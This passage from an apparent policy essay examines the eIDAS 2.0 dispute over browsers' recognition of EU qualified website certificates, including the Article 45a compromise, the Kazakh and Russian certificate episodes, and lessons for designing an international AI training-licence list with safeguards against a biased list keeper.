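The defenders had a better argument about power. A few private companies, mostly American, decided which European issuers could do business on the web, and an issuer that disagreed had no public authority to appeal to. Google also issues website certificates itself, so it regulates its competitors. The defenders wanted publicly supervised lists to replace some of that private discretion, and called this digital sovereignty. The scientists replied that browsers already accepted many European issuers, and that the EU's Digital Markets Act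 already banned large browser makers from favouring their own services.

*eIDAS 2.0, QWACs And The Security Of The Web*, a blog post on the dispute, counts 146 certificates belonging to issuers of qualified website certificates. At least one browser accepted 115 of them, and no browser accepted the other 31. The post describes Certinomis, a French issuer that remained on the EU's list after Mozilla stopped trusting it. It calls Mozilla's concerns legitimate and predicts that the new law will make Mozilla trust Certinomis again.

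Both sides feared a real kind of abuse, but the critics had stronger evidence. Investigators had traced false certificates for Google's websites to French and Indian state bodies. Supporters could show that browser makers had a conflict of interest, but they had no comparably clear case of a browser maker removing an issuer to help its own business. One later removal does look awkward, because Entrust had complained that browsers' decisions about their lists lacked a legal basis before Google stopped accepting its new certificates in 2024. Entrust's long record of broken promises explains the decision well enough, but a list keeper that is party to a political dispute will attract suspicion.

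### Who has the last word under Article 45a?

The final law, adopted in 2024, kept the duty to recognise qualified certificates and the ban on extra mandatory requirements. The consolidated text on EUR-Lex requires browsers to display the verified identity "in a user-friendly manner", though small companies are exempt for their first five years as browser makers.

Article 45a lets a browser maker take "precautionary measures" against particular certificates if it has substantiated concerns about a security breach or a loss of integrity. For example, if Mozilla discovered that a Maltese issuer had given certificates to impostors, it could stop recognising those certificates. It would have to explain its concerns and measures in writing, without undue delay, to the Commission, the Maltese supervisor, the issuer and the certificates' holders. The supervisor would then investigate. Unless the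 investigation led to the certificates losing their qualified status, the supervisor would have to ask Mozilla to end its measures.

The national supervisor therefore makes the final decision on whether a certificate is qualified, even if the supervisor contributed to the problem. The scientists had suggested letting a majority of the EU's national representatives overrule a supervisor, but lawmakers didn't include this. The grounds for acting are also narrow, so Entrust's late reports and missed deadlines would probably not have counted as a breach of any identified set of certificates.

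The law's preamble gives browser makers much more freedom. Recital 65, also on EUR-Lex, limits recognition to confirming who is behind a website and lets browser makers secure and encrypt connections as they think best. The European Parliament's *Amendment 7* (2024) reproduces a statement in which the Commission says the same. Recitals guide the interpretation of EU law but can't override its articles, so the wording that protects this freedom has less legal force than the duty to recognise.

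Engineers found a way to satisfy both. ETSI (2025) set out two ways to use qualified certificates. A website can use one qualified certificate for both identity and encryption, but the issuer must then satisfy the browser maker as well as the EU. Or the website can use two certificates. An ordinary one, from an issuer on the browser's own list, secures the connection, and the website uses the key of its qualified certificate to sign a small file containing the ordinary certificate's fingerprint. The browser checks that the qualified certificate comes from an issuer on the EU's lists and covers the same website, that the signature is valid, and that the fingerprint matches. It can then display the company's name.

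If a government-controlled issuer signed a false qualified certificate under the second approach, the browser might show the wrong company name, but an attacker would still need a false ordinary certificate to read the traffic. Ristić (2025), in *QWAC Technical Details Emerge*, thought this approach let browsers comply more easily and with less politics, but warned that it meant much more work for website operators.

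Some issuers still wanted more, and in October 2025 the German industry association Bitkom (2025) asked the European Commission to state that issuers of qualified certificates needn't belong to a browser's root programme. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2527* (2025), adopted that December, refers to the ETSI standard but doesn't include such a clause. It applies from 6 January 2027.

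Browser makers have begun to comply in the meantime. The code change *Populate EUTL in TrustStoreChrome* made Chromium, on which Chrome is based, use the EU's trusted lists to check issuers of qualified certificates. Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q2* (2026) announced support from Firefox 153, which came out on 21 July according to Mozilla's *Firefox 153 release notes for developers (Stable)* (2026). The feature is on by default on desktop computers, and Mozilla's *enable QWACs by default on desktop* notes that it doesn't affect Android phones. Mozilla's source code checks the identity certificate against a separate set of trusted issuers.

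Browser makers have also continued to remove European issuers from their own lists. Google's cut-off dates for Netlock and Firmaprofesional both came after the new law took effect. There seems to be no public case of a browser maker using Article 45a, so nobody knows what would happen if a supervisor asked one to reverse its decision and it refused.

Dikshit and colleagues concluded that the compromise had imposed no new issuers on browsers' connections, and that many arguments on both sides still depended on how people implemented it. They interviewed 15 experts, but nobody from a browser maker or the Commission agreed to take part. Several interviewees feared that politics could slow the response to an incident. One proposed a single European contact point, such as the cybersecurity agency ENISA, so that every case would follow the same fast route.

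The settlement was possible because engineers could separate a website's identity from its connection. A training licence is harder to divide, because accepting it means letting the run start. States could still copy part of the idea by using the list to determine which regulators are recognised, while letting country A pause a particular run if it gave its safety reasons in writing. Country B's own regulator should not then decide whether the pause ends.

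### Kazakhstan and Russia go their own way

The scientists also predicted that other governments would demand the same privileges from browsers, as some had already tried. Bundesdruckerei, the German state printing company, answered that the EU's audits and supervision made its system quite different from an authoritarian one. That is true, but a government that wants to intercept traffic could describe its own supervision the same way.

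After Kazakhstan failed to get onto Mozilla's list, its internet providers told customers in July 2019 to install a government root certificate themselves. A system in the country's network then used it to intercept traffic to sites including Facebook and Google. Researchers at the University of Michigan found at least 37 targeted domains. The interception stopped in August, and later that month Google, Mozilla and Apple blocked the certificate, even on computers whose owners had installed it. When Kazakhstan tried again in December 2020, browser makers blocked the new certificate too.

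After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, sanctions led foreign certificate authorities to stop serving some Russian websites, including those of banks. Russia's digital ministry then set up a national certificate authority and offered free replacement certificates. Chrome, Firefox and Safari don't trust this authority by default, but the browser made by Yandex, a Russian company, does. Yandex said it would accept the new certificates only for websites on a published list, which would limit their use for intercepting traffic. Sberbank, the country's largest bank, began moving its websites to the national certificates in September 2022 and advised customers to install them or use a Russian browser.

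The main difference was that Kazakhstan depended on foreign browsers, which it couldn't make accept its certificates, while Russia had a browser of its own. In AI licensing, cloud providers and chips would take the place of the browser. The United States has both, and China has its own versions, so if a list keeper removed either country, that country could probably keep its own licences in use, as Russia could with its certificates.

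### Keeping the list keeper honest

A list keeper that wanted to hold back a French developer could do so without removing France's regulator, using steps that might each look reasonable on their own. It could open one enquiry after another, ask for files that reveal the developer's methods, and suspend new licences just before an important training run.

Requiring the list keeper to publish its reasons is the easiest protection to provide. If it must name the rule, describe the evidence and print France's reply, other countries can compare the case with earlier ones, as WoSign's head did when defending the Chinese issuer CNNIC. Published reasons are less useful when the evidence is secret, and they don't oblige anyone to reverse a bad decision.

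The list keeper could also record every edition of the list in a public log. Without the log, it could send one cloud provider an edition that leaves out France and show everyone else the normal one. Providers would accept only logged editions, so France could see any edition that left it out.

A court could reverse an unfair removal, but powerful states can disable courts or ignore them. The World Trade Organization's appeal body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges. An agreement can guard against such blocking by letting an outsider fill empty seats. When China refused to take part in an arbitration over the South China Sea, the president of another tribunal appointed the missing arbitrators. The full panel ruled against China in 2016, but China rejected the ruling. A court would probably protect France from the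 list keeper quite well, because the list keeper would have to obey the court, but it would do much less to make a great power obey the list keeper.

Shared keys would stop any one government from changing the list alone, but they would let a few key holders protect an ally that broke the rules or block changes to the list until their demands were met.

Rival blocs could also share control of the hardware. Aarne and Petrie describe a chip with two guarantee processors, one from each bloc, which locks if their outputs don't match. A hidden flaw in one processor would be of little use unless the other had it too, and other countries could trust the chip if they believed the two blocs wouldn't collude. Aarne and Petrie suggest the security overhead might rise from 5 to 10 per cent of the cost. They advise against letting bloc A alone supply the processor that controls bloc B's chips, because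 A could misuse the operating permits to restrict those chips.

If there were several independent lists, a regulator wrongly removed from one could turn to another. How much this helps depends on how many lists a provider consults. Suppose there are three lists, each with a 10 per cent chance of removing a sound regulator and the same chance of keeping a bad one.

| The provider accepts a regulator if it is on | Chance that a sound regulator is shut out | Chance that a bad regulator is accepted |
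|---|---|---|
| Any one list | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| At least two lists | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| All three lists | 27.1% | 0.1% |

The web resembles the bottom row. Educated Guesswork, a blog about internet security, explains that a certificate authority in practice needs acceptance from Mozilla, Google, Apple and Microsoft, so any one of them can shut it out. AI licensing would drift towards the top row, because developers can shop around for a provider. The figures that make a two-out-of-three rule look like a good compromise assume that the lists make independent mistakes. Rival blocs would make predictable ones, because each would keep its friends and remove its enemies, leaving the third list to decide every disputed case.

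Published reasons and a public log would be worth having under any design because they make abuse easier to see without making a justified removal much harder. Vetoes and extra lists also protect honest regulators, but they protect a cheating government equally.

### One cloud provider, two lists

If the United States and China each led a bloc with its own list, a cloud company with data centres in both blocs would have to decide which licences to accept in each. Suppose one list has 20 regulators, the other has 12, and 8 are on both. If the company accepted only regulators on both lists, it could serve developers from 8 countries. If it followed the local list at each data centre, it could serve developers from all 24 countries, but those from 16 of them could use data centres in only one bloc.

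The obvious policy of following the local list would not work for some customers. A training run spread across data centres in both blocs would need a licence that both accept. A developer refused a licence in one bloc could train in the other and bring the finished model back, so each bloc would also have to check foreign models before release.

Governments might not let the company follow the local list. The United States already applies some of its export rules to goods made abroad with American technology, and it could forbid an American cloud company from serving a Chinese-licensed run anywhere in the world. A Chinese law of 2021 lets Chinese companies sue organisations that carry out foreign sanctions against them. The company could then break American law if it accepted the customer, or face a Chinese lawsuit if it refused. It would probably split into two businesses with separate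 owners, staff and keys, or leave one of the blocs.

After such a split, no company would see both halves of the market, and each bloc would know less about what the other was training. The blocs could limit the damage by keeping a joint list of stolen keys. Neither bloc would gain from letting thieves sign licences in its name, and each could report a theft without giving the other any say over its regulators.
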